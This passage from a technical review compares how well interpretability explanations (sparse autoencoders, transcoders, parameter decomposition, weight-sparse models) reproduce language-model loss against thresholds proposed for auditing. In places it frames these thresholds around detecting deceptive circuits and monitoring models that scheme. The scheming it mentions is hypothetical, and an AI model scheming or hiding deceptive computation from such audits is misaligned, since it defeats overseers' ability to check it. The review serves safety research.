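Greenblatt has also described ambitious success as explaining 90 percent of the optimization that training applied to a randomly selected part of the model, provided that the unexplained 10 percent is as important per bit as the rest. Without that condition, the explanation could leave out exactly the abilities that matter, as one with a 98 percent loss score could. He expected an explanation that met this standard to need at least 100 million words for a model with a trillion parameters.

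### Positions since 2023

Shlegeris has come to think that the standard is right but that no one will meet it. In January 2024 he wrote that faithful explanations of realistic models are infeasible, so measuring their faithfulness no longer seemed very important to him. He recommended judging techniques that use a model's internals by how well they perform on practical tasks. In the podcast, Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall that disappointing scores for published explanations were part of why they left the field. Greenblatt also complains that interpretability researchers once spoke of decoding entire models into understandable code, and have since changed their goal with little public acknowledgement.

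Nanda has moved towards their view of what interpretability can prove. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) argues that neither interpretability nor behavioural tests will provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence without a breakthrough. Proving that a model contains no deceptive circuit seems incredibly hard to Nanda, who asks how much of the model one would have to understand, "90%? 99%? 99.99%?", but gives no answer.

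One commenter replied that 99.9 percent would be enough for a different reason. Researchers could discard the original model and run their understanding of it instead, which would exclude any deceptive circuit in the last 0.1 percent. Shlegeris agreed in principle but said that, as far as he knew, existing explanations covered about 20 to 50 percent of the tiny parts they addressed. Nanda objected that a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can include a lot that nobody has understood, for instance through the exact strengths of its entries. A stricter definition of understanding might fix that. Nanda would still worry about what could emerge from a long tail of heuristics that make sense individually, but thought the plan could plausibly help if anyone could carry it out.

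The same post contains two other percentages that readers could confuse with loss recovered. Nanda loosely defines a highly reliable safeguard as one with a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome. In reply to a question about probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's activations), Nanda would be "shocked" if they could detect things with more than 99 percent confidence in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models. Both figures describe how often a safeguard works. An explanation that recovers 99 percent of the loss could support a detector that is much more or much less than 99 percent reliable.

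Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, gave a lower figure in his introduction to the interview. He wrote that picking up 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time should help people "muddle through", provided that other techniques fill in the gaps. If the two proportions are independent, researchers would have about an 81 percent chance of detecting a given concept on a given occasion. That rate could be valuable for monitoring, since a monitor would have several chances to notice a model that schemes repeatedly, but it would be much too low to show that a concept is absent.

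By December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had stopped pursuing complete understanding. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes a turn to work that researchers can check on today's models with objective tasks connected to a safety goal. Shlegeris had recommended something close to this, although Nanda remained considerably more hopeful about what the field could contribute.

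### The proposed thresholds compared

The proposals use several units and serve different purposes, so some of the apparent disagreement is not real.

| Threshold | Share of what | Purpose | Reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | Loss recovered against a simple baseline | Staying above the previous model | GPT-4 falls to GPT-3.5's level below this | Greenblatt |
| About 99% | Loss recovered by an understandable explanation | Auditing large models for scheming | The explanation should cover something the previous model lacks | Greenblatt |
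| About 99%, sometimes many nines | Precision with which a few variables determine a part | Individual findings about a network | Other influences must be small enough to ignore | Wentworth |
| "Many nines" | Reliability of an explanation | Understanding transformative models | Weak models already score highly | Shlegeris |
| About 99.9% | Features listed (the unit is implied) | Ruling out a deceptive feature | Any missing feature could be the dangerous one | Nanda |
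| 80% | A large model's advantage over a small one on a task | Showing that an explanation captures new abilities | The small model already counts as zero | Shlegeris |
| 75% or 90% | Training compute | Ambitious understanding of a model's parts | Loss improves slowly as compute grows | Greenblatt |
| 90%, 90% of the time | Concepts a model is using | Monitoring alongside other methods | Other techniques fill in the gaps | Wiblin |

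Neither Shah nor Marks proposed a figure.

The corrected Chinchilla curve lets us compare thresholds for loss with thresholds for compute. If the baseline's loss is 5 nats above Chinchilla's, an explanation that recovers 98 percent of the loss predicts as well as a model trained with about 6 percent of Chinchilla's compute. Recovering 99 percent corresponds to about 21 percent of the compute, and 99.9 percent to about 84 percent. Explaining 75 percent of the compute requires recovering about 99.8 percent of the loss, and explaining 90 percent requires about 99.94 percent. Greenblatt's targets for compute are therefore much stricter than his target of recovering 99 percent of the loss.

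## How large the measured gaps are

Measured gaps range from under 0.01 nats, when researchers replaced the output of one attention layer, to more than 2 nats, when they replaced every MLP in a model. The smallest gaps come from sparse autoencoders whose entries nobody has fully described. Explanations that people understand well have recovered much less of the loss.

### Explanations of single attention heads

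The participants in the 2023 dialogue considered replacing induction heads, which help a model continue repeated text, with Python code for strict induction. They guessed that the code would recover 10 to 20 percent of the heads' effect on the loss, counting mean ablation as zero. They based this guess on Redwood Research's causal scrubbing results, but it is rough, since Redwood's published score for the textbook account in a two-layer model was 35 percent. Strict code misses the many variants of induction that real heads also perform, such as matching a longer passage.

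Researchers could explain more of the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 Small, which discourages repetition. They recovered 77 percent of its effect when they restricted it to suppressing copies. A stricter explanation also specified what the head searches for in the earlier text. When they kept only the part of the search signal that they thought mattered, the share recovered fell to 30 to 40 percent.

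The researchers also looked for other things the head might do. They sampled from the 5 percent of cases in which it helped most and set aside those that an algorithm recognised as copy suppression. Most of the rest were variants of it, such as cases where the tokenizer had split a word differently because no space came before it. So a description can fit nearly every example that people inspect and still fail to account for most of the head's effect once someone spells out the mechanism.

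Both percentages are shares of one head's effect, so converting them to nats would require the size of that effect.

### Sparse autoencoders at one layer

Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-entry GPT-4 dictionary on 40 billion tokens. With the dictionary's reconstructions substituted in, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10 percent of its compute. The researchers used passages of only 64 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about abilities that depend on long documents. The substitution test can be run without reading the dictionary's entries, and nobody has read all 16 million.

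Some papers on open models, such as Delisle and Tan's, give gaps in nats, but others give only percentages. For Qwen3-8B, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists scores of 96.8 to 98.9 percent for dictionaries with about 64,000 entries. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports 99.1 to 99.3 percent at layer 18 of the same model, with zero ablation as the baseline. Its three designs scored almost the same, but their entries differed in usefulness. Classifying text with a single entry was 67 percent accurate with the standard design and about 81 percent accurate with the two new ones.

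A gap can also be negative. *ScopeSAE* (2026) compares three SAE designs at 64 active entries. Two raised the loss by 0.10 and 0.11 nats, and the paper's own design lowered it by 0.20. The paper describes a negative gap as previously unreported, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues had seen a smaller one at Gemma-7B's last attention layer. A perfect copy of the activations would leave the loss unchanged, so an improvement of 0.20 nats shows that the SAE altered the computation. That SAE shouldn't count as a better explanation than one with a gap of zero.

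The largest open collections now cover much bigger models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models, the largest with 30 and 35 billion parameters, and presents them mainly as tools for steering, evaluating and training models. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe a similar collection, *Gemma Scope 2*, for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They plot the loss gaps as curves and find consistently larger gaps for the residual stream than for MLP or attention outputs. In Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with SAEs on attention outputs tending to preserve the model's performance worst. So there is no general rule about which part of a layer is easiest to replace.

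### Dictionary size, sparsity and model size

Developers of SAEs can reduce the gap by adding entries to the dictionary or by letting more of them be active at once. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 dictionaries for the share of the activations' variance that remains unexplained, given $n$ entries of which $k$ are active:

$$e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

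The second term does not depend on $n$, so it sets a floor that a larger dictionary cannot remove. The table applies the formula to two levels of sparsity.

| Active entries | 131,000 entries in total | 16.8 million | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 42% unexplained | 30% | 20% |
| 128 | 34% | 23% | 18% |

With 32 active entries, making the dictionary 128 times larger removes a little over half of the error that extra entries could remove. The last column is an extrapolation, and unexplained variance differs from lost performance. But Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed sparsity, the loss gap closely followed the reconstruction error, so extra entries probably can't eliminate the loss gap either.

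Larger dictionaries also take much more compute to train. The number of tokens needed to finish training a GPT-4 dictionary with $n$ entries grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$. If the compute per token is proportional to $n$, a dictionary with ten times as many entries needs about 45 times as much compute.

Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, reduced the compute needed by sending each activation to one of several smaller dictionaries. In GPT-2 Small, eight dictionaries of 24,576 entries each recovered more of the loss than a single one, with about the same compute per activation. When they divided 24,576 entries among several dictionaries, they recovered less of the loss than with one undivided dictionary, partly because the separate dictionaries learned duplicate entries. More entries do not always help; in He and colleagues'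 attention layers, dictionaries with 65,000 entries preserved performance less reliably than those with 16,000.

More active entries usually reduce the error. For one Gemma-2-2B dictionary that Delisle and Tan measured, going from 38 to 76 active entries lowered the unexplained variance from 22.6 to 18.6 percent. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, going from 86 to 170 active entries raised the loss recovered from 98.4 to only 98.7 percent. Using 100 times as much training data, with about 86 active entries, raised it to 98.9 percent.

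When more entries are active, a person reading the explanation has more to consider at every token. Gao and colleagues found that simple explanations based on patterns of tokens also worked less well as the number of active entries rose. McDougall and colleagues found little change in automated interpretability scores, but each score covers a single entry, so the scores don't measure how hard it is to follow 150 entries at once.

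Gao and colleagues compared models that shared GPT-4's design and found that larger models needed more entries to reach the same reconstruction error. Adding entries also reduced the error more slowly in the larger models.

### Models trained to be readable

An alternative is to train a model that is easier to understand from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small OpenAI models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

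They then looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15 on each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, when everything outside the circuit was set to its average. Giving the two possible answers equal probability would result in a loss of 0.69. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits from ordinary models with the same pretraining loss.

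The researchers spent about a day interpreting each of three circuits by hand. One circuit counts open brackets by averaging a signal over the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list wrongly, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. Few other interpretability results show this much understanding of a model. More recently, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models.

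Making a model more readable by making its weights sparse greatly reduces its performance. With the total number of parameters fixed, sparser models had higher loss. A sparse model needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to match an ordinary one. Making the models larger improved the trade-off, but the researchers consider weight-sparse models unlikely ever to reach the frontier. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described it as difficult to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

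Training a readable model also doesn't help us understand an existing one unless someone connects the two. The OpenAI researchers began to do this by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer model, with small translators between their activations. Changing the sparse model's representation of which quotation mark had opened a string made the ordinary model much more likely to close it with the other kind. A second edit, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well.

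### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition splits up an existing model's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq and colleagues wrote each of the 24 weight matrices in their four-layer model as a sum of very simple matrices, called components, leaving out only the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. They also trained a function to estimate how important each component is at each token. About 10,000 components were in use overall, and an average of 205 mattered at each token.

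The original model had a loss of 2.71 nats. With all the components switched on, the loss was 2.72, a level the original model had reached after 82 percent of its training. This is a good reconstruction, but it doesn't yet show which components matter for a given prediction.

When the researchers kept only the components with an estimated importance above zero, the loss rose to 2.94, equivalent to that of a model trained with 12 percent of the compute. A stricter cutoff gave a loss of 3.02, equivalent to 8 percent. When they randomly left the supposedly unimportant components partly on, the loss was 2.84, equivalent to 27 percent.

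These shares of compute come from unfinished checkpoints of a very small model. Unfinished checkpoints tend to make a replacement look better than it is. On the corrected Chinchilla curve, a gap of only 0.2 nats corresponds to about 1 percent of the compute, so the same gaps would mean a much smaller share of compute in a large model.

Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the most harmful combination of supposedly unimportant components to leave on. After 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 nats, and after 160 steps it was 25 nats. They argue that a decomposition need not withstand every such search, but the measured error can depend heavily on which combinations someone tests.

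The researchers traced several behaviours through the components and edited one by hand. Many components have a recognisable role, such as responding to newlines, but nobody has described all 10,000.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applies parameter decomposition to Qwen3-8B, one weight matrix at a time. It evaluates the components mainly on whether they are interpretable and can be edited, so it doesn't give a comparable loss gap. On Gemma-2-2B, a language model picked out an unrelated example from among a component's activating examples 62 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent, no better than chance, for Bushnaq and colleagues' method. The older method's results on a four-layer model may therefore not carry over to larger models.

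### Replacing many layers at once

Errors grow as researchers replace more of a network. Bushnaq and colleagues found this even with only four MLPs, and a deeper model has more places for errors to accumulate. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) replaced every MLP in a version of Pythia-410M that predicts cell types. The loss rose from 2.48 to 4.63 nats, while removing the MLPs raised it to 12.67. The transcoders recovered 79 percent of the loss, but the altered model typically gave the correct token only about 12 percent of its original probability. The gap of 2.15 nats averages 0.09 for each of the model's 24 MLPs, which would look small in a test that replaced only one.

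Image models show a similar pattern. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), performance stayed close to the original when transcoders replaced only late layers but declined when they replaced all layers at every position.

Anthropic's replacement models are the best-known attempt to do this in language models. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They kept the original attention layers. In the 18-layer model, the largest replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of test prompts.

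The researchers measured this rate only on prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. This excluded the easiest tokens and the ones the model got wrong, so the rate does not describe ordinary text. Agreement improved as they added features and was higher than with separate transcoders for each layer. The rate can't be converted to nats, because two models can agree on the most likely token while giving it very different probabilities.

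To make their diagrams of individual predictions readable, Ameisen and colleagues also removed the less influential features. This typically made a diagram ten times smaller and reduced the behaviour it explained by 20 percent. Even then, it often contained hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections.

Whole-network tests on newer models remain uncommon. Gemma Scope 2 includes cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models (270 million and 1 billion parameters), because the number of transcoder parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* trains transcoders on models as recent as Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B. It measures the whole replacement model's KL divergence and how often its top prediction is correct, separately from how well it reconstructs each layer's output. Bushnaq and colleagues' 67-million-parameter network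 appears to be the largest language model in which researchers have replaced attention and MLPs together and reported the loss.

### The results in a common unit

Where the losses are known, the table converts each gap to loss recovered against a token-frequency baseline, whose loss is again assumed to be 7 nats. The loss-recovered column is blank for results reported only as percentages, shares of compute or rates of agreement, and for the cell-type model, whose data are not ordinary text.

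| Model and part replaced | Replacement | Gap (nats) | Result on another scale | Loss recovered, 7-nat baseline | Understood by a person? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Code for strict induction | – | 10–20% against mean ablation (estimate) | – | Yes | 2023 dialogue |
| GPT-2 Small, one attention head | Copy suppression | – | 77%, or 30–40% if stricter | – | Mostly | 2023 dialogue |
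| Pythia-160M, one MLP | Transcoder | – | About 25% of training | – | No | Paulo and Belrose |
| Pythia-160M, one MLP | One-sentence descriptions | – | About as bad as deleting the output | – | Yes | Paulo and Belrose |
| GPT-4, one layer | SAE, 16 million entries | – | 10% of compute; 98.2% against zero ablation | – | No | Gao and colleagues |
| Gemma-7B, one layer | SAE | 0.21 | 99.25% against zero ablation | 95.3% | No | Rajamanoharan and colleagues |
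| Llama-3.1-8B, one layer | SAE | 0.089 | – | 97.9% | No | Delisle and Tan |
| Qwen3-8B, one layer | SAE, 65,536 entries | – | 99.1–99.3% against zero ablation | – | No | *Size Doesn't Matter* |
| Four-layer model, all four MLPs | Separate transcoders | 0.56–0.99 | – | 77–87% | No | Bushnaq and colleagues |
| Four-layer model, 24 weight matrices | All components | 0.01 | 82% of compute | 99.8% | No | Bushnaq and colleagues |
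| Four-layer model, 24 weight matrices | Important components only | 0.23–0.31 | 8–12% of compute | 93–95% | In part | Bushnaq and colleagues |
| Cell-type model, all MLPs | Transcoders | 2.15 | 79% against removing the MLPs | – | No | *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis* |
| 18-layer model, all MLPs | Cross-layer transcoder | – | Same top token on 50% of selected prompts | – | In part | Ameisen and colleagues |

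Weight-sparse models are not in the table because they do not replace part of an existing model.

On the 7-nat scale, the Llama-3.1-8B dictionary scores just under 98 percent, the point at which Greenblatt estimated that GPT-4 would drop to GPT-3.5's level. A threshold of 99 percent would allow a gap of 0.043 nats, about half of what Delisle and Tan measured. The important components of the four-layer model leave a gap at least five times that limit. A threshold of 99.9 percent would allow 0.004 nats, about a twentieth of the Llama gap.

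The scores above 99 percent for Gemma-7B and Qwen3-8B use zero ablation as the baseline. Gemma-7B's score falls to 95.3 percent on the 7-nat scale. Converting the Qwen3-8B score to that scale would require the underlying losses.

Greenblatt set targets of 75 and 90 percent for training compute. The GPT-4 dictionary reached 10 percent, and the important components of the four-layer model reached 8 to 12 percent. Only the version with every component switched on exceeded 75 percent.

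Greenblatt's 99 percent was also meant for explanations a person can understand. The best such explanation in the table scores 77 percent and covers a single attention head in GPT-2 Small.

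## How much of the gap is missing understanding and how much is damage from the substitution

Researchers' best human-readable account of a single attention head recovers 77 percent of the head's effect on the loss. The other 23 percent may be computation that nobody has understood, damage from putting an imperfect copy into a network that trained only with the real values, or both.

In the 2023 dialogue, Nanda suspected that part of such gaps comes from "clumsiness in our ablations". Any substitution gives the later layers activations at least slightly different from those they received in training. For example, layer normalisation rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each block reads it, so an inserted value of the wrong size changes how much everything else in the stream counts. One attention head may also partly cancel another's output, so replacing the first can leave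 the second's output uncancelled.

Shlegeris did not see why the extra loss shouldn't mean that the explanation was wrong in an important way. Nanda agreed that it would be very bad if the unexplained part contained a genuinely different algorithm.

How the gap divides between the two causes affects how strict a threshold should be. If an explanation recovers 98 percent of the loss and half of the remaining gap is damage from the substitution, its omissions account for only 1 percent of the loss, and it arguably meets a 99 percent standard that its raw score fails. The two causes are hard to tell apart because damage always begins with some error in the substituted copy. Distinguishing them requires finding out whether that error contains anything the network needs.

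### Comparing SAE errors with random errors

If an SAE's errors were harmless noise, they should affect the output about as much as random noise of the same size. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, tested this on GPT-2 Small with 2 million tokens of text. For each activation $\mathbf{x}$, Gurnee measured the distance to the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and picked a random point at the same distance:

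$$\|\mathbf{x}_{\text{random}}-\mathbf{x}\|_2 = \|\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{x}\|_2$$

Inserting the reconstructions into the residual stream changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as inserting the random points, measured by KL divergence. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

Gurnee ruled out some simple causes. SAE reconstructions tend to be shorter than the real activations, but this did not account for the difference. Errors compounding across the text did not explain it either, because the ratio stayed above 2 when Gurnee replaced the activation at a single token. Individual results varied widely, from reconstructions that did no more harm than a typical random point to ones that did far more.

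Gurnee concluded that SAEs make systematic errors and may be missing important parts of what the model represents. One commenter drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that an SAE's errors may do more damage than random ones because it has found the right directions. Later layers may respond to activations only along particular directions and filter out small disturbances. A random vector in a space with hundreds of dimensions is almost perpendicular to all of those directions, so it has little effect. An SAE that gets the strengths along those directions slightly wrong concentrates its error where later layers are sensitive.

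The random points were also a poor comparison. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, while Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point anywhere. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the test with more realistic directions, such as the difference between two real activations from other texts. Errors in these directions generally did about as much harm as the SAE's errors. The match was close at layer 6 but varied considerably between layers.

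This weakens the evidence that SAE errors are unusually harmful, but it doesn't show that they are noise. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two activations is a mixture of real features. An SAE error that does as much harm as such a difference could therefore consist of features that the dictionary missed or got wrong.

Separate work supports Nanda more directly. Real activations in GPT-2 are surrounded by plateaus, where small changes hardly affect the output. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from SAE entries. These matched some of the statistics and geometry of real ones but lacked the plateaus. If reconstructions of real activations lack them too, small errors could do more harm than their size suggests. The experiment makes this plausible but doesn't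 measure how much of the loss gap the effect would explain.

### What the errors contain

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the errors of SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a linear map $B$ that predicts the error from the original activation, and used it to split the error in two:

$$\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \underbrace{B\mathbf{x}}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}-B\mathbf{x})}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

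The linear part accounted for 15 to 72 percent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. Error this predictable suggests that an SAE repeatedly fails on the same directions, as it would if its dictionary lacked certain features.

Larger dictionaries shrank the linear part but left the nonlinear part roughly constant in the middle layers. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active entries, the unexplained variance on the fitted curve is 31 percent for a dictionary of 16,000 entries and 22 percent for one of a million. The nonlinear part makes up about 12 percentage points of both figures.

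Engels and colleagues then added each part of the error back to the reconstruction and measured the loss. Each part narrowed the gap roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have contributed slightly more than its share.

The nonlinear part of the error seems to contain fewer undiscovered features than the linear part. An SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59 percent of its variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for one trained on the linear error, and its entries were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. This gives some support for counting the linear part as missing understanding and the nonlinear part as damage. But the nonlinear part may also contain structure that no sum of a few directions can capture, which would still be missing understanding, and a larger dictionary of the same kind would not supply it.

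SAE errors can also carry information that a specific task depends on. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a report from an AI Safety Camp project, looks at how Gemma-2 2B chooses a plural verb after words such as "The girls that the assistants hate". The researchers replaced the SAE errors at the last word with their averages in the residual stream of all but the last two layers. The model's score fell to 0.13, on a scale where 1 is its normal performance and 0 is its performance with everything averaged. Restoring the normal values of about 25 important dictionary entries in layers 18 and 19 raised the score to between 0.75 and 0.85.

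The result fits the researchers' earlier suspicion that the errors contain intermediate steps in computing a feature, spread over several layers, and that an SAE picks up the feature only once it is complete. If so, a researcher who reads only the dictionary entries sees the finished feature, such as "the subject is plural", but misses much of the computation that produced it. The result also fits damage from the substitution, since restoring the correct values in layers 18 and 19 would repair a disturbance from earlier layers just as well.

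### Interference weights

Some of a network's connections do nothing useful, so a good explanation could leave them out. Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic trained a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, 2026). They rewrote it as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. All these connections pass through a residual stream with only 256 dimensions, so many are side effects of others. Interference weights are the connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. For instance, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

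Leaving out a harmful connection should lower the loss, so interference doesn't directly explain why explanations score badly. But it can make partial replacement risky, because other connections have to outweigh the harmful ones. The same model contains a clear case of the cancellation that Nanda described. A feature that responds to line breaks in code receives information about the token's position along two paths, and the two signals almost exactly cancel, so position has little effect on the feature. If an explanation replaced one path with something that ignored position, the signal from the other path would make the feature depend heavily on position.

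Turner and colleagues removed the 70 percent of connections with the least effect on the model's outputs, and the loss rose by only 0.01 nats. Removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. Yet in a random sample, 47.6 percent of connections lowered the loss on average, although many of those estimates were too small to distinguish from zero. If that share holds for the whole model, removing 70 percent of the connections discards more than a third of the helpful ones, so the loss can rise very little even when over 50 million slightly helpful connections are missing.

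The strongest connections were overwhelmingly helpful. In each family, the strongest helpful connection had at least ten times the effect of the strongest harmful one. So, at least in this model, a large gap is unlikely to come from leaving out noise.

### Training the replacement on the model's outputs

One remedy is to train the replacement differently. An ordinary SAE learns to copy activations accurately, whether or not the details matter to the model. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) instead insert the reconstruction, run the rest of the network, and train the SAE to minimise the KL divergence from the original predictions, along with a sparsity penalty. An SAE trained this way might produce the right output through different computations in the later layers, so a second version also penalises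 differences between the original and altered activations in every later layer.

*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) found that most end-to-end training of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is unnecessary. Karvonen trained SAEs in the ordinary way and switched to a mixture of KL divergence and reconstruction error for only the last 25 million tokens. This reduced the loss gap by 20 to 50 percent. A much smaller correction, adding rank-2 matrices to the SAE's weight matrices, achieved more than half of that benefit. Combining several kinds of correction added little, so they were probably all fixing the same error.

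This is good evidence for Nanda's view. A rank-2 correction can store little missing knowledge, and the dictionary had no more entries than before, so at least part of the gap seems to come from a simple mismatch between the copy and the later layers.

A lower gap doesn't guarantee a better explanation. Karvonen found that SAEs trained end to end from the start had similar losses to the briefly adjusted ones but did notably worse on several tests of whether their entries isolate particular concepts. The two kinds of SAE may have found different features that produce similar outputs, although the order of the training data may also have contributed. Lee and Heimersheim expected end-to-end features to influence GPT-2's predictions more strongly than ordinary SAE features, but found that they did not.

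### Retraining the rest of the network

Another remedy, which Nanda was open to in theory, is to retrain the rest of the model around the unchanged explanation. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with SAEs on Gemma 2 models. They froze the SAE and the original weights, then trained small additions to the layers after the SAE on 15 million tokens. This closed 30 to 55 percent of the loss gap. In one test, changing only the first layer after the SAE gave 88 percent of the improvement from changing all the later layers.

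The effect was much larger with several SAEs inserted at once. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, the loss was 7.83 nats, and retraining brought it down to 2.78. The small additions are unlikely to have learned 5 nats' worth of missing knowledge from 15 million tokens. Most of that loss was probably damage, because each SAE received inputs that the earlier ones had distorted.

Even a generous allowance for damage leaves a large gap in GPT-4, which had a compute-equivalent of 10 percent with Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary in place. If retraining closed 30 to 55 percent of GPT-4's loss gap too, and all of the improvement came from repairing damage, the exponent from the corrected Chinchilla fit would put the compute-equivalent between 18 and 32 percent, still far below Greenblatt's lower target of 75 percent.

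Retraining risks teaching the rest of the network what the explanation left out. In the extreme case, researchers could delete a layer and train the other layers to take over its work. The loss gap would almost disappear even though nobody had explained anything. A milder form of the problem occurred in Bushnaq and colleagues' jointly trained transcoders, which learned to compensate for one another's errors.

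Chen and colleagues found that retraining brought the activations in later layers slightly closer to the original model's, so the network had not switched to an entirely different computation. But the retrained Gemma-2-2B scored slightly higher than the original on two benchmarks even with the SAE removed, so the additions may have done more than repair damage.

Retraining layers before the SAE is also risky because it can change what they send through the dictionary. Karvonen notes that with some SAE designs, these layers can "cheat" by activating more entries. Other designs fix the number of active entries, but an entry might still come to represent something different from what its label describes.

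Researchers can estimate how much the network has relearned by repeating the retraining with a replacement that explains nothing, such as the component's average output. If the loss falls nearly as far as it did with the explanation, they can infer little about the explanation from the improvement.

### Does equal loss mean equal ability?

A large model damaged by the substitution may fail in different ways from a smaller model with the same loss, so the two may not have similar abilities.

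In *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, Anders and Bloom (2024) ran standard benchmarks with SAEs inserted. Chen and colleagues did the same for three sizes of Gemma 2. The table shows their scores on the MMLU exam questions and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. Standard errors are 0.3 to 0.5 points.

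| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, with SAE | HellaSwag, original | HellaSwag, with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 49.3 | 44.2 | 55.0 | 50.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0 | 64.2 | 61.2 | 58.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72.1 | 70.9 | 65.3 | 61.0 |

With an SAE inserted, the 27B model does about as well as the intact 9B model on HellaSwag and slightly better on MMLU. Inserting an SAE into the 9B model removes 47 percent of that model's advantage over the 2B model on HellaSwag, but only 28 percent on MMLU. If inserting an SAE were equivalent to making the model smaller, the scores on both tests should match those of the same smaller model. They don't seem to, although some of these differences are close to the margin of error. A proper test would also have to match the models by loss, which this comparison doesn't do.

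Damage can also be much worse than the loss suggests. *Line of Sight* (2025) tested SAEs in a model that processes both images and text. Their loss recovered, measured against zero ablation, was fairly competitive with results from text-only models. Replacing the activations for image tokens alone lowered the model's accuracy on questions about pictures only slightly. But when the researchers replaced the activations for all tokens, accuracy fell to near chance and the model could not give a coherent answer. They attributed this to the SAEs having trained mainly on image captions, while the test used more complex multiple-choice questions. A small model with a comparable loss would not necessarily fail in this way.

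A compute-equivalent is therefore a sound way to express how well an altered network predicts text, but it is weak evidence of what the network can do. Greenblatt's argument for 99 percent still holds, because it requires only that an explanation with a large gap *could* have left out everything new.

### Separating the two causes

Researchers could separate missing understanding from damage by substituting the explanation into the model and then briefly retraining the later layers on text that doesn't involve the ability they want to test. To test whether an explanation covers a model's knowledge of chemistry, for example, they would retrain on text with no chemistry in it, then measure both the loss and the success rate on chemistry problems. The retrained layers could adjust to the explanation's format but would have little opportunity to relearn chemistry. If performance on chemistry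 recovered along with everything else, the explanation probably preserved the necessary information. If the general loss gap closed but chemistry did not recover, the explanation probably left that information out.

Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. In the first, researchers would replace the component with its average output, which contains no information about the current text. Any recovery after retraining would show how much the rest of the network can do without the component. In the second, they would distort the real activations reversibly, for instance by stretching them along some directions, until the loss gap matched the explanation's. This removes no information, so the whole gap would be damage, and the recovery would show how much of it this amount of retraining can repair. If the explanation recovered as fully as the distorted activations, it would probably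 be missing little that matters for chemistry.

The same experiment could test whether equal loss means equal ability. Researchers would choose a smaller model from the same family and adjust the explanation and the reversible distortion separately until each raised the large model's loss to the smaller one's. They could add a third version of the large model, with its parameters rounded until it reached the same loss. If all four networks solved the same kinds of problems at the same rates, a compute-equivalent would be a fair guide to ability as well as to loss.

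## Claims that a partial explanation can support

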